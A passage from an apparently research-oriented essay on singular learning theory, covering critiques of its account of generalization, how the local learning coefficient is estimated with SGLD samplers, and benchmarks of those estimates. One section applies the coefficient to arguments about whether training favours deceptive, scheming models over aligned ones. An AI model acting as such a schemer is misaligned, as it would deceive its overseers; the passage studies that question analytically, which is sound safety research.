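Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but disputes the step from a low learning coefficient to a simple function. Whether that step is valid depends on the parameter-function map, the rule that determines which function each parameter setting produces. Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that can represent any polynomial up to the fourth degree:

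f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

Given a single data point, x = 1 with output 1, the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant is intuitively the simplest, but Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest local learning coefficient, because it leaves the long products of parameters at zero, where many of the parameters can vary without changing the function.

The example doesn't quite work as stated. If x is always 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five polynomial coefficients, and all five functions have an LLC of 1/2. If x varies instead, and each function in turn is the true one, the rules for sums and products give an LLC of 5/2 at the most degenerate settings in every case. Only the multiplicity differs, rising from 7 for the constant to 11 for x⁴. This favors x⁴, but only through the log log n term, which is smaller than the LLC's log n term.

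The general point survives, as a model with one parameter shows:

f(x) = 1 + w(x⁴ − 1) + w(1 − w)²

This model is the constant 1 at w = 0 and x⁴ at w = 1. If every example has x = 1 and output 1, the squared error is w²(1 − w)⁴. The LLC is 1/2 at the constant and 1/4 at x⁴, so the odds in favor of x⁴ grow as the fourth root of n. The theory does not rule out such a model. Skalse concludes that we need a separate assumption that low LLCs go with simple functions in neural networks, and thinks this assumption is probably true. But in Skalse's view, if we also assume that the parameter-function map favors simple functions, we don't need the rest of the theory to explain generalization.

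In the discussion below the post, Murfet distinguished two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering this, apart from gaps such as the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. Murfet agreed that the theory was far from answering that, and that some introductory posts could give readers the wrong impression. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet still thought the theory made progress on the second question by turning it into the question of why neural networks have low coefficients on natural data.

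Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory doesn't ignore the parameter-function map, since the coefficient depends on it. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Skalse's criticism. Given the map, the theory predicts what a Bayesian learner will prefer. It doesn't explain why the maps of neural networks lead to preferences that suit real problems.

Another commenter sketched an argument for this in neural networks. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four is learning it. The learner can set the spare unit's outgoing weights to zero, which leaves its incoming weights free to vary. Functions that need fewer units therefore have lower coefficients. Skalse replied that this explains good generalization only if small networks describe the world well. But the argument still identifies a kind of simplicity that neural networks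 favor under Bayesian learning, which is the kind that matters for a simplicity claim about deception.

Skalse also objected that the theory deals with unlimited data, where classical results already guarantee generalization. This objection matters less for deceptive alignment, because those results only cover new examples from the training distribution, and a deceptive model would do well on these too. No amount of data can separate two models that agree on all of it, so the difference in their coefficients still matters.

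### Restating the safety arguments

Hubinger's argument about the length of goals doesn't carry over directly to the LLC. "Make paperclips" may be a short goal in English or in a programming language, but its effect on the LLC depends on how a particular network implements it and how much the training loss changes when the network's weights change. An LLC version of the argument would have to show that a deceptive solution leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary than an aligned one.

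Arguments about speed don't apply to the LLC either. Carlsmith's main point against schemers is that they have to do extra reasoning, but the LLC doesn't depend directly on how much computation a network does. In the voting example, the program with three readings does more computation and has the lower LLC.

The LLC also doesn't measure the kind of simplicity in Belrose and Pope's argument that networks favor smooth functions, because it depends on how the loss changes with the parameters, not how the output changes with the input. If the cue that triggers a schemer never occurs in training, parameters that affect only its response to that cue add nothing to the LLC.

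Arguments about the number of parameters a model needs are easier to restate in terms of the LLC. In the simplest case, each parameter that no longer matters lowers the LLC by 1/2. Carlsmith estimated that a schemer would save at most 50 parameters out of a trillion and considered this negligible. Saving 50 would lower its LLC by 25, which at a million examples gives it an advantage of about 345 nats, or odds of 10^150 to 1. The advantage depends on the absolute difference between the two solutions, not on its share of the whole network. But this calculation assumes equal losses, and the constants in the volume law could easily outweigh the advantage, as in the earlier example of curvature along 1,000 directions.

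The counting argument, which relies on the large number of goals that a deceptive model could have, can also be stated in terms of the LLC. If the network's weights can move smoothly from one such goal to another without changing its behavior in training, those directions are flat, and the LLC is lower than it would be if training fixed the goal. If the goals are instead separate points in parameter space, they don't change the LLC. A million of them would add only about 14 nats to the log odds, as much as an LLC gap of 1 would add at a million examples.

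Flat directions among goals don't by themselves make deception the simpler solution. A deceptive model must also compute that it should cooperate, and errors in that reasoning would raise the training loss unless the network can correct them. An aligned model doesn't need this step, but training has to specify its goal more precisely. The theory alone doesn't determine whether the extra reasoning or the more precise goal adds more to the LLC.

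## How the coefficient is estimated from a checkpoint

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises, on average, at random parameter settings near the checkpoint. The more degenerate the solution, the less the loss rises. They use this estimate because a large network has far too many parameters for anyone to measure the volume of the low-loss region around the checkpoint directly.

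### The estimator

Let w* be the checkpoint and L(w) the average loss of a parameter setting w on n examples. The method has five steps:

1. Start at w*.
2. Draw nearby parameter settings at random from the local posterior, a probability distribution that favors low loss.
3. Average the loss of these draws.
4. Subtract the loss at w*.
5. Multiply by nβ, the number of examples times the inverse temperature.

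As a formula:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*)

The local posterior gives each setting w a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²)

where ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint. The first term makes settings with high loss unlikely, and a larger inverse temperature β makes them more so. The second term makes distant settings unlikely, and a larger localization strength γ keeps the draws closer to w*.

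With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000. If the draws' average loss is 0.001 nats above the checkpoint's, the estimated LLC is about 72.

### Why this recovers the LLC

The volume law explains the multiplication by nβ. Suppose for now that the localization term is negligible and the multiplicity is 1, and let K be the amount by which a setting's loss exceeds the loss at w*. The volume of settings with an excess of at most K is proportional to K^λ, so the volume of a thin shell at excess K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The local posterior weights that shell by e^(−nβK). The excess loss of a random draw therefore has a density proportional to

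K^(λ−1) × e^(−nβK)

This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess by nβ gives λ.

The inverse temperature cancels in this argument, so any value that keeps the draws in the region where the volume law holds would work. But the argument uses the population loss, while a real estimate uses the loss on a finite dataset. Watanabe addressed this in 2013 by showing that if β = 1/log n, the average of n × L(w) over the posterior matches the free energy in its two largest terms, nL(w*) + λ log n. The free energy itself is hard to compute because it requires an integral over a whole region of parameters. Subtracting nL(w*) from the average and dividing by log n gives λ, with a random error that shrinks only as 1/√(log n). This is the estimator above, since nβ = n/log n.

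*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates the conditions under which the local version of the estimate is correct on average as the number of examples goes to infinity. The draws must come from a bounded region in which no point has a lower loss than w* and no point with the same loss has a lower LLC. The technical conditions of singular learning theory must also hold.

### Drawing the samples

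The usual way to draw from the local posterior is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps. Starting from w*, each step changes the parameters by

(ε/2) × [−nβ × (gradient of the loss on a batch) + γ × (w* − w)] + noise

where ε is the step size and the noise is an independent normal random number for each parameter, with variance ε. The gradient term moves the parameters downhill, the second term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling. One run of this process is a chain. The computer needs the batch loss to calculate the gradient anyway, so recording it for the average costs almost nothing. A chain costs about as much as the same number of ordinary training steps.

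Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. The estimate is too low if the steps are too small for the chain to get far enough from the checkpoint, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that raise the estimate or make the chain diverge. To check the step size, they use a formula from a related sampler that rejects steps with too much numerical error. They recommend a step size at which that sampler would accept 90% to 95% of steps. If the rate is lower, the step size should be reduced, although they mistakenly reverse this advice in their appendix.

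The batch size determines how noisy the gradients and recorded losses are. The early part of a chain, called the burn-in, still reflects its start at w*, where the loss is low, so researchers discard it. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, and they warn that if it is still rising even slowly, the estimate of the coefficient can be far too low. In most of their experiments they kept only the last 10% of each chain.

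Running several independent chains shows how much the estimate varies by chance, but not whether the chains are long enough. Chains that all start at w* and stop too early can give the same wrong estimate.

### A worked example

A quadratic loss shows how the settings affect the result even when the sampling is perfect. Take three parameters and the loss

L = ½ × (1 × w1² + 0.01 × w2² + 0 × w3²)

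with the checkpoint at zero. The curvatures are 1, 0.01 and 0. The loss rises in two directions, each of which adds 1/2 to the LLC, so the true value is 1.

In a direction with curvature h, the local posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average loss from that direction is h/2 times the variance. Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

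The contributions at nβ = 1,000 are:

| Curvature | True contribution | Estimate at γ = 1 | Estimate at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

At γ = 100, the pull toward the checkpoint is much stronger than the slope of the loss in the second direction. The draws stay too close to the checkpoint for that slope to matter, so the direction looks almost flat.

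Only the ratio γ/(nβ) affects the estimate here. A direction whose curvature equals this ratio contributes half of its true value, and directions with much lower curvature contribute almost nothing. The estimator therefore counts directions whose curvature is high compared with γ/(nβ), while the LLC counts every direction in which the loss curves upward. Because the estimate depends on these settings, it is hard to interpret without them.

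Real chains add further errors, and in the same example with γ = 1, no single step size suits both directions if the chain is short. A step size of 0.001 is too coarse for the steep direction, which contributes 0.67 instead of 0.50 however long the chain runs. At about 0.004 the chain diverges. A step size of 0.0001 almost removes the error in the steep direction, but the chain then spreads so slowly in the second direction that after 200 steps it has reached only a fifth of its final variance there, and that direction contributes 0.09 instead of 0.45.

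### A separate step size for each parameter

Many researchers now use a version of SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning. It keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter and divides that parameter's step size by the square root of the average, so parameters with larger gradients get smaller step sizes. The sampler scales the noise to match, so it still draws from roughly the same local posterior as long as the step sizes change slowly. Preconditioning helps less when the steep and shallow directions are combinations of many parameters, because it adjusts each parameter separately.

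Hitchcock and Hoogland compared both samplers on a small language model. When they set the step size too high, the preconditioned sampler returned no number, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one.

Preconditioning also matters for the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, in which rescaling adjacent layers changes the weights but not the function. Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small network by factors covering eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same apart from sampling error. But they set the preconditioner by hand to match the rescaling, which isn't possible for an ordinary checkpoint.

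The localization term is not invariant under this symmetry, because it depends on ordinary distance between parameter settings. The one-ReLU network described earlier has an LLC of 1/2 at two settings of its weights, but its largest curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1,000, the quadratic formula gives 0.40 at the first setting and almost 0.50 at the second. With strong localization, the estimate therefore depends on which of the equivalent weight settings is used.

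### Refined coefficients

The estimator can also measure one part of a network, or the whole network on different data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines both variants.

The weight-refined LLC is defined in the same way as the ordinary LLC, except that the volume covers only one component's weights, with the rest of the network held fixed. The component studied is usually an attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones. To estimate the weight-refined LLC, one applies each SGLD step to the component's weights and leaves the others at their checkpoint values.

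The refined LLCs of a network's components don't generally add up to the LLC of the whole network. For the loss (w1 + w2)², each parameter has a refined LLC of 1/2 at the origin, but the pair also has an LLC of 1/2, because a change in one parameter can cancel a change in the other. For the loss w1² × w2², each parameter has a refined LLC of 0 at the origin, because the loss stays at zero if only one of them moves, but the pair has an LLC of 1/2.

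The data-refined LLC replaces the training distribution with another, such as computer code instead of general text. The gradients and recorded losses then both come from the new data. Wang and colleagues found two attention heads whose weight-refined values were nearly identical on the training data but clearly different on code. This suggested that one head had specialized.

The LLC doesn't depend on inputs outside the training distribution, and it can be measured on new data only if the checkpoint is also a local minimum of the loss on that data. This makes it hard to compare two competing solutions on inputs where they behave differently, because a solution that does badly on those inputs usually won't be at a local minimum there. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a case where the requirement can hold. The loss is regret, the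 shortfall from the best achievable reward, and the parameters with the lowest regret stay the same when the researchers change the mix of situations or other settings that define regret.

### Settings in published work

Researchers have used very different settings. Lau and colleagues chose theirs mainly on deep linear networks, where they could compare estimates with known values. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tried localization strengths from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and also used deep linear networks to narrow down its settings. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of the Pythia language models, whose training checkpoints are public. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled from the same kind of local posterior around a 9-billion-parameter model, but to measure how the model responds to changes in the data rather than its LLC.

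| Work | Model | γ | nβ | γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Deep linear networks | 1 | 8,700 to 72,000 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| *Patterning in Practice* | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 50,000 | 300 | 167 |

If the loss were quadratic, the last column would be the curvature at which a direction contributes half its full amount to the estimate. The rows aren't directly comparable because curvatures differ between networks, but the ratio varies across rows by a factor of more than a million.

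Chain lengths vary too. Lau and colleagues ran 10,000 to 50,000 steps on deep linear networks. Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps each, or 100 steps each for models with at least a billion parameters. Even with chains this short, one estimate for the largest Pythia model took about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Urdshals and colleagues report that Watanabe's inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, was too small for stable estimates. They seem to take n as the batch size, since a batch of 32 gives an nβ of about 9, while a million examples would give about 72,000. They acknowledge that the choice of temperature affects their estimates in ways they don't fully understand.

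The usual advice is to tune the settings once and keep them fixed for every checkpoint in a comparison. Lau and colleagues did this for their image models and manually removed the few runs that diverged or gave negative estimates. Software has made the procedure fairly routine. Hitchcock and Hoogland used a library called devinterp to estimate the LLC of an attention head throughout the training of a small language model, trying four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. Each curve took about 15 minutes to compute.

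### Where practice departs from the theory

The theory assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum, but developers usually stop training before reaching one, and many studies deliberately measure checkpoints from the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a plain slope with no curvature at all. If the gradient has length g, the estimate is

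−(nβ)² × g² / γ

With nβ = 1,000 and a gradient of 0.01, this error is −1 at γ = 100 and −100 at γ = 1. The draws move downhill, so their average loss is lower than the checkpoint's. Weak localization gave the better estimate in the quadratic example, but here it makes the error a hundred times larger. Cai proposes an estimator based on the variance of the loss, which doesn't need the checkpoint's loss, but a nonzero gradient affects it too.

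A negative estimate shows that something is wrong, but a slope too small to make the estimate negative could still lower it without anyone noticing.

The theory also assumes a region with a hard boundary, whereas the localization term only makes distant settings less likely. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still recovers the LLC for suitable localization strengths, but they haven't proved it or worked out which strengths are suitable. If γ stays fixed while n grows, the pull toward the checkpoint becomes negligible compared with the loss. This removes the error in the quadratic example, but a chain that ran long enough would eventually move to any better solution elsewhere. If two solutions had equal losses, long chains started from either one would spend most of their time near the solution with the lower LLC, and the two estimates would be the same. The estimates can differ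 only if each chain stays near its starting point, which in practice may depend on the chains being short. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the question of which region a chain actually explores as central to explaining why the method works.

Batches add noise to both the gradients and the recorded losses. Lau and colleagues found that in a small ReLU network, SGLD gave estimates similar to those of a slower sampler that used the whole dataset and corrected its numerical errors. The checkpoint's own loss has to be measured more carefully, because any error in it is multiplied by nβ. Urdshals and colleagues computed this loss from eight batches of 32 texts. If the loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over 256 texts is typically off by about 0.03 nats. That error changes the estimate by about 1 at nβ = 30, but would change it by more than 2,000 at nβ = 72,000.

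Short chains may not reach the local posterior, and how far they travel depends heavily on the settings. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), weights typically moved by almost five times their usual size under the documented settings, but by less than a tenth of it under strong localization. Longer chains may not solve this. The existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the loss doesn't steepen too quickly far from the solution, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for every deep linear network with more than one layer. On such a loss, a step from a distant point can overshoot and land somewhere even steeper, so the chain can diverge.

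Because of these problems, Wang and colleagues claim only that there is reason to think their values for language models are in the right order, not that the values are accurate. The right order might be enough for a simplicity claim, but the order can also depend on the settings. Suppose solution A has two directions with curvature 1, solution B has three with curvature 0.01, and all their other directions are flat. The true LLCs are 1 for A and 1.5 for B. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the estimates are 1.00 and 1.36, which is the right order. At γ = 100, they are 0.91 and 0.14, so B wrongly appears more degenerate.

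*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a trained network. The estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of the localization strength when all other settings were held fixed. The paper concludes that comparisons need identical settings, but the example of A and B shows that identical settings aren't sufficient, since both solutions had the same γ each time. Anyone comparing two solutions should therefore repeat the measurement over a range of localization strengths and check whether the order changes.

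## How accurate the estimates are where the answer is known

Checking an LLC estimate directly requires the exact LLC, which mathematicians have worked out for very few networks. Most tests so far have used deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearities.

### Why exact values are rare

To compute an LLC exactly, one has to find coordinates in which the loss near the solution is a product of powers. The loss w1² + w2² is a sum, but substituting w1 = u and w2 = uv turns it into

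u² × (1 + v²)

The second factor is never zero, so only u² matters. The substitution also scales areas by |u|. A coordinate that appears to the power k in the loss and to the power h in the area scaling factor gives the value (h + 1)/k, and the LLC is the smallest such value. Here k is 2 and h is 1, so the LLC is 1, the same value we got earlier from the area of the disc. A second substitution covers the points that the first misses and also gives 1.

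In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that such coordinates, which mathematicians call a resolution of singularities, always exist. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe finding them as intractable in general, and no other exact method is known.

Deep linear networks are an exception. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. But many combinations of matrices have the same product, which makes the loss highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the solutions that fit the data perfectly. The table shows the formula's values for networks whose layers are all 100 × 100 matrices and whose correct output is always zero.

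| Layers | Parameters | LLC of a regular model of this size | Lowest LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2,625 |

Adding layers adds parameters but lowers the coefficient. Lau and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the formula to randomly drawn networks with up to 800 hidden layers.

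Other perfect solutions of the same network can have higher LLCs, even when they compute exactly the same function. The two-layer network outputs zero if both matrices are zero, and this solution has the lowest LLC, 3,750. It also outputs zero if the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible. The LLC of that solution is 5,000, because the loss near it rises as the square of the change in the first matrix, and each of that matrix's 10,000 weights adds 1/2.

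Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi showed in 2024 how to classify all these solutions. For every run of consecutive layers, they list the rank of the layers' product, which is the number of independent directions in its output. Solutions with the same list of ranks have the same LLC, which can be computed from the list.

### The first test and its reference value

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on 545 random deep linear networks, ranging from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. The estimates stayed close to Aoyagi's values at every size. In a second version, they trained each network with SGD and measured the solution it reached, as one would in practice. The accuracy was about the same.

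They tuned the sampler separately for each size class, and the largest networks needed steps 25 times smaller than the smallest ones did. They also had fewer results for the largest networks, with 54 in the 100-million class compared with about 100 in each of the four smallest classes. This was partly because of the compute required and partly because some chains diverged.

Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with reference values that may have been too low. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC of any perfect solution, but they measured randomly generated solutions, which could have higher LLCs. For the two-layer network above, the reference value would be 3,750 even if the sampler started at the solution whose LLC is 5,000. A correct estimate would then look a third too high, and an estimate 25% too low would look perfect. With 20 layers, the true value could be almost twice the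 reference.

Lau and colleagues pointed out the distinction in an appendix. They didn't expect the LLCs of equally good solutions to differ much, but were not certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland later treated the reference value as only a lower bound on the true LLC and designed a benchmark without this problem.

### A benchmark with exact answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland start from two kinds of solution whose rank patterns they know, so they can compute each LLC exactly. "Special" solutions have the lowest LLC possible for the function they compute, like the one with two zero matrices. "Generic" solutions have randomly chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. To make both kinds look more like ordinary weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland apply random changes of basis between the layers, which don't change the LLC.

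The special solutions come from networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million parameters. The exact calculation for generic solutions involves a series of optimization problems that gets longer quickly as the network grows, so those tests stop at about 10,000 parameters. Each test runs one chain of 50,000 steps on each of 100 random networks, and the estimate uses only the last 5,000 steps.

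They compared five samplers. Two are the plain and RMSProp-preconditioned versions of SGLD described earlier. Like the RMSProp version, AdamSGLD sets a step size for each parameter, but it follows a running average of recent gradients. SGHMC and SGNHT give the parameters momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs.

Hitchcock and Hoogland measured the relative error, which is the difference between the true and estimated values divided by the true value. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but one can't tell which step size that is without knowing the true value. The two adaptive samplers, RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network.

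The samplers also differed in how often their runs failed. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its chains diverged and gave no estimate, so the averages cover only the remaining chains.

The adaptive samplers ranked clearly ahead of the others at 10 million parameters and more narrowly ahead at 100 million. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters, so the best sampler may depend on the size of the network.

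Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because RMSProp's failures are easier to notice. When its step size is too large, the loss spikes during sampling and the estimates come out orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest value the true coefficient can have in a network with d parameters. Adam's estimates get worse gradually, with no obvious sign of a problem in the loss curves.

### Whether the order survives

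To support a claim that one solution is simpler than another, it might be enough for the estimates to rank the two correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often the estimates matched the order of the true LLCs, using all pairs of networks within a size class. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers again did well over a wider range of step sizes than the others. They also began to rank networks correctly at step sizes still too small to give accurate values, so an imperfectly tuned sampler can still give a useful ranking.

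Many of these pairs are easy to rank, though. Networks in the 10-million class have widths between 500 and 2,000. For ten layers and a correct output of zero, Aoyagi's formula gives an LLC of 68,750 at the smallest width and 1,100,000 at the largest. A sampler's estimates can be far off and still rank these two correctly. Competing solutions belong to the same network, and their LLCs may be much closer.

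The absolute size of the error also matters, because the posterior odds depend on the difference between two LLCs. Carlsmith's saving of 50 parameters corresponds to a difference of 25, while a 1% error on an LLC of 3,750 is 37.5. An estimator that does very well on the benchmark could therefore miss this difference, unless its errors at the two solutions cancel.

The errors may not cancel, because the bias depends on how degenerate the solution is. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic solutions in their small networks, using the best step size they had found for each sampler.

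| Sampler | At special solutions | At generic solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate |
| SGLD with RMSProp | Slightly too high | Consistently too high |
| AdamSGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high |
| SGHMC | Accurate, but with more scatter | Accurate |
| SGNHT | Accurate, but with more scatter | Accurate |

Larger steps did not fix SGLD's underestimates and only made more chains fail. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the adaptive samplers' overestimates.

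For two solutions of one network, these biases would tend to exaggerate the gap rather than reverse it. SGLD would underestimate the lower LLC, and the adaptive samplers would raise the estimate of the higher LLC more than that of the lower one. The exaggeration matters when calculating odds, because estimating a gap of 20 instead of 10 would double the log odds. The biases may not have the same direction in other kinds of network.

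SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall in this comparison, but the adaptive samplers did better at special solutions in large networks. Nobody knows which would do best at generic solutions in large networks, because the exact values take too much computation to find.

### No theorem behind the results

No convergence theorem covers these samplers on linear networks with more than one layer, because the loss steepens too quickly far from the solution. With two layers, the loss can grow as the fourth power of the weights and its gradient as the cube. Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved in 2011 that the version of SGLD that uses the whole dataset at each step diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

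Such proofs concern sampling from the whole parameter space, while LLC estimation needs only the neighborhood of one solution. A proof for a bounded region might be possible, but it would not apply directly to these experiments, which use a pull toward the starting point to keep the sampler close, not a hard boundary. The evidence that the samplers work is therefore experimental and comes mostly from one family of networks.

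Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent conditions that the parameters must meet to stay at zero loss. In other models it can be lower. For example, the loss w⁴ is zero under one condition, w = 0, but the LLC there is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Tests of a sampler on deep linear networks don't cover solutions like this.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

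The benchmarks also start at exact or well-trained solutions, not at checkpoints from mid-training. The standard estimate can be negative at such checkpoints because the draws move to where the loss is lower, as Cai's example of a plain slope showed in the previous section.

Cai's alternative builds on a method that Toru Imai proposed in 2019. The standard estimator uses the mean of the gamma distribution that the excess loss follows near a minimum with multiplicity 1. The variance of that distribution is λ/(nβ)², so one can also estimate the LLC as

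(nβ)² × variance of the loss across the draws

Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so this method doesn't need the loss at the checkpoint. But researchers usually measure the loss of each draw on a small batch of data, and variation between batches adds to the variance. Multiplying by (nβ)² then greatly magnifies this added variance.

Cai's correction measures this noise separately by computing the loss on several fresh batches at each parameter setting the chain visits. The parameters are the same for every batch, so any differences between these losses are noise. The correction then calculates how much noise remains in the batch average and subtracts it from the variance across settings. Cai proves that the result is correct on average for the settings the chain visited, even if the chain has not run long enough to represent the local posterior.

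The loss w² has an LLC of 1/2. In a test on it with artificial noise, the uncorrected variance gave an estimate of 6.8 and the corrected variance gave 0.58. Most of the remaining error came from the sampler's finite step size. For w1² × w2², which also has an LLC of 1/2 but a multiplicity of 2, the corrected estimate was 0.43, close to the roughly 0.42 that a perfect sampler would return at the same settings. The shortfall from 1/2 comes from the logarithm in the volume law and shrinks slowly as nβ grows. By Cai's formula, nβ would have to rise from 10,000 to about 10^41 to reduce the shortfall to 0.01.

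Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and measured them after every epoch, or pass through the data. The noise correction used 512 batches of 64 images at each parameter setting.

| Epoch | Standard estimate | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance | Noise as a share of uncorrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
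| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

The standard estimate was negative on average through epoch 8, although an LLC can't be negative. After that it kept rising. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, while the corrected variance rose in all five. All three methods used the same chains, so whether complexity appears to rise or fall late in training depends on the method.

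Even with the noise removed, the variance is not an LLC. On a plain slope with gradient g, the variance method gives (nβ)² × g²/γ. This error is the same size as the standard estimate's, but it is positive and so harder to spot. When Cai subtracted the slope's effect from the measured losses, the late rise was no longer consistent across the networks.

The variance method is also more sensitive to localization than the standard method. In a quadratic loss, a direction whose curvature equals γ/(nβ) contributes half its true value to the standard estimate but a quarter to the variance estimate. In the MNIST networks, letting the chain move eight times as far from the checkpoint raised the corrected value at epoch 40 from 65 to 840. Cai therefore presents the result as a diagnostic at a stated scale, not as an estimate of the LLC.

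Computing both estimates could still be a useful check that takes little compute. The two should agree when the point is a minimum of multiplicity 1, the sampling is good, and the localization is weak enough. If they are far apart, as at epoch 1, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

### Where new reference values may come from

Exact values for networks with nonlinearities would make better tests, and two papers from 2026 point to some. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the nonlinear function each hidden unit applies. The bounds cover some solutions in which the network has more hidden units than it needs.

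To calculate the bound, one writes the activation function as a sum of powers of its input and counts the powers from the lowest exponent up. Each power counted adds 1/2 to the bound. The count stops before the exponents add up to more than the number of weights leading into the spare units, or when it reaches the number of weights leading out of them, whichever comes first.

In a network with one input, one output and 100 tanh hidden units, where the correct output is always zero, all 100 hidden units are spare, so the powers counted can add up to at most 100. The powers in the Taylor series of tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first ten add up to exactly 100. The bound on the LLC is half the number of powers counted, which is 5. A regular model with the same 200 parameters would have an LLC of 100.

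The bound matches Aoyagi's exact 2009 value when the network has one input and tanh units. This network would be a useful test because it has the kind of degeneracy that deep linear networks lack. Its weights must meet 100 independent conditions for the output to be exactly zero. Half of that number is 50, which is ten times the LLC.

The bound can be loose when there are more inputs. It gives 5,000 for the two-layer linear network of width 100 from the start of this section, while the exact value is 3,750. An upper bound can show that an estimate is too high, but not that it is too low. Kurumadani does not cover networks with more than one hidden layer.

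The second paper, *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026), studies the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly an attention head attends to each input. The model works on graphs instead of text, and everything except these two matrices stays fixed. Only the product of the matrices affects the output, so the problem resembles that of a two-layer linear network.

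If the inputs have d dimensions, the head has k, and the correct product has rank r, the LLC is

r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With d = 64 and k = 16, the two matrices have 2,048 parameters, so a regular model would have an LLC of 1,024. The formula gives 896 if the correct product has the full rank of 16 and 696 if its rank is 8. A head that has less to compute therefore has a lower coefficient.

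The result assumes that every small change to the product changes the attention pattern on some input. Whether this is true depends on the data and has to be checked in each case. The result also holds only at solutions where the head's unused dimensions are zero in both matrices, or can be made so by a change of basis. Other solutions, where the unused dimensions are nonzero but cancel out, may have different values. Varadarajan and colleagues have not yet tested any sampler against their formula, but they propose testing SGLD and two slower methods.

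## Experiments in which training could reach either of two known solutions

The most direct way to test a simplicity claim is to train networks on data that two known rules both fit, estimate the LLC of each solution, and see which one training produces more often. The closest attempt so far trained small transformers on strings of parentheses. Related experiments compare networks that memorize with networks that generalize.

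### Two rules that fit the same data

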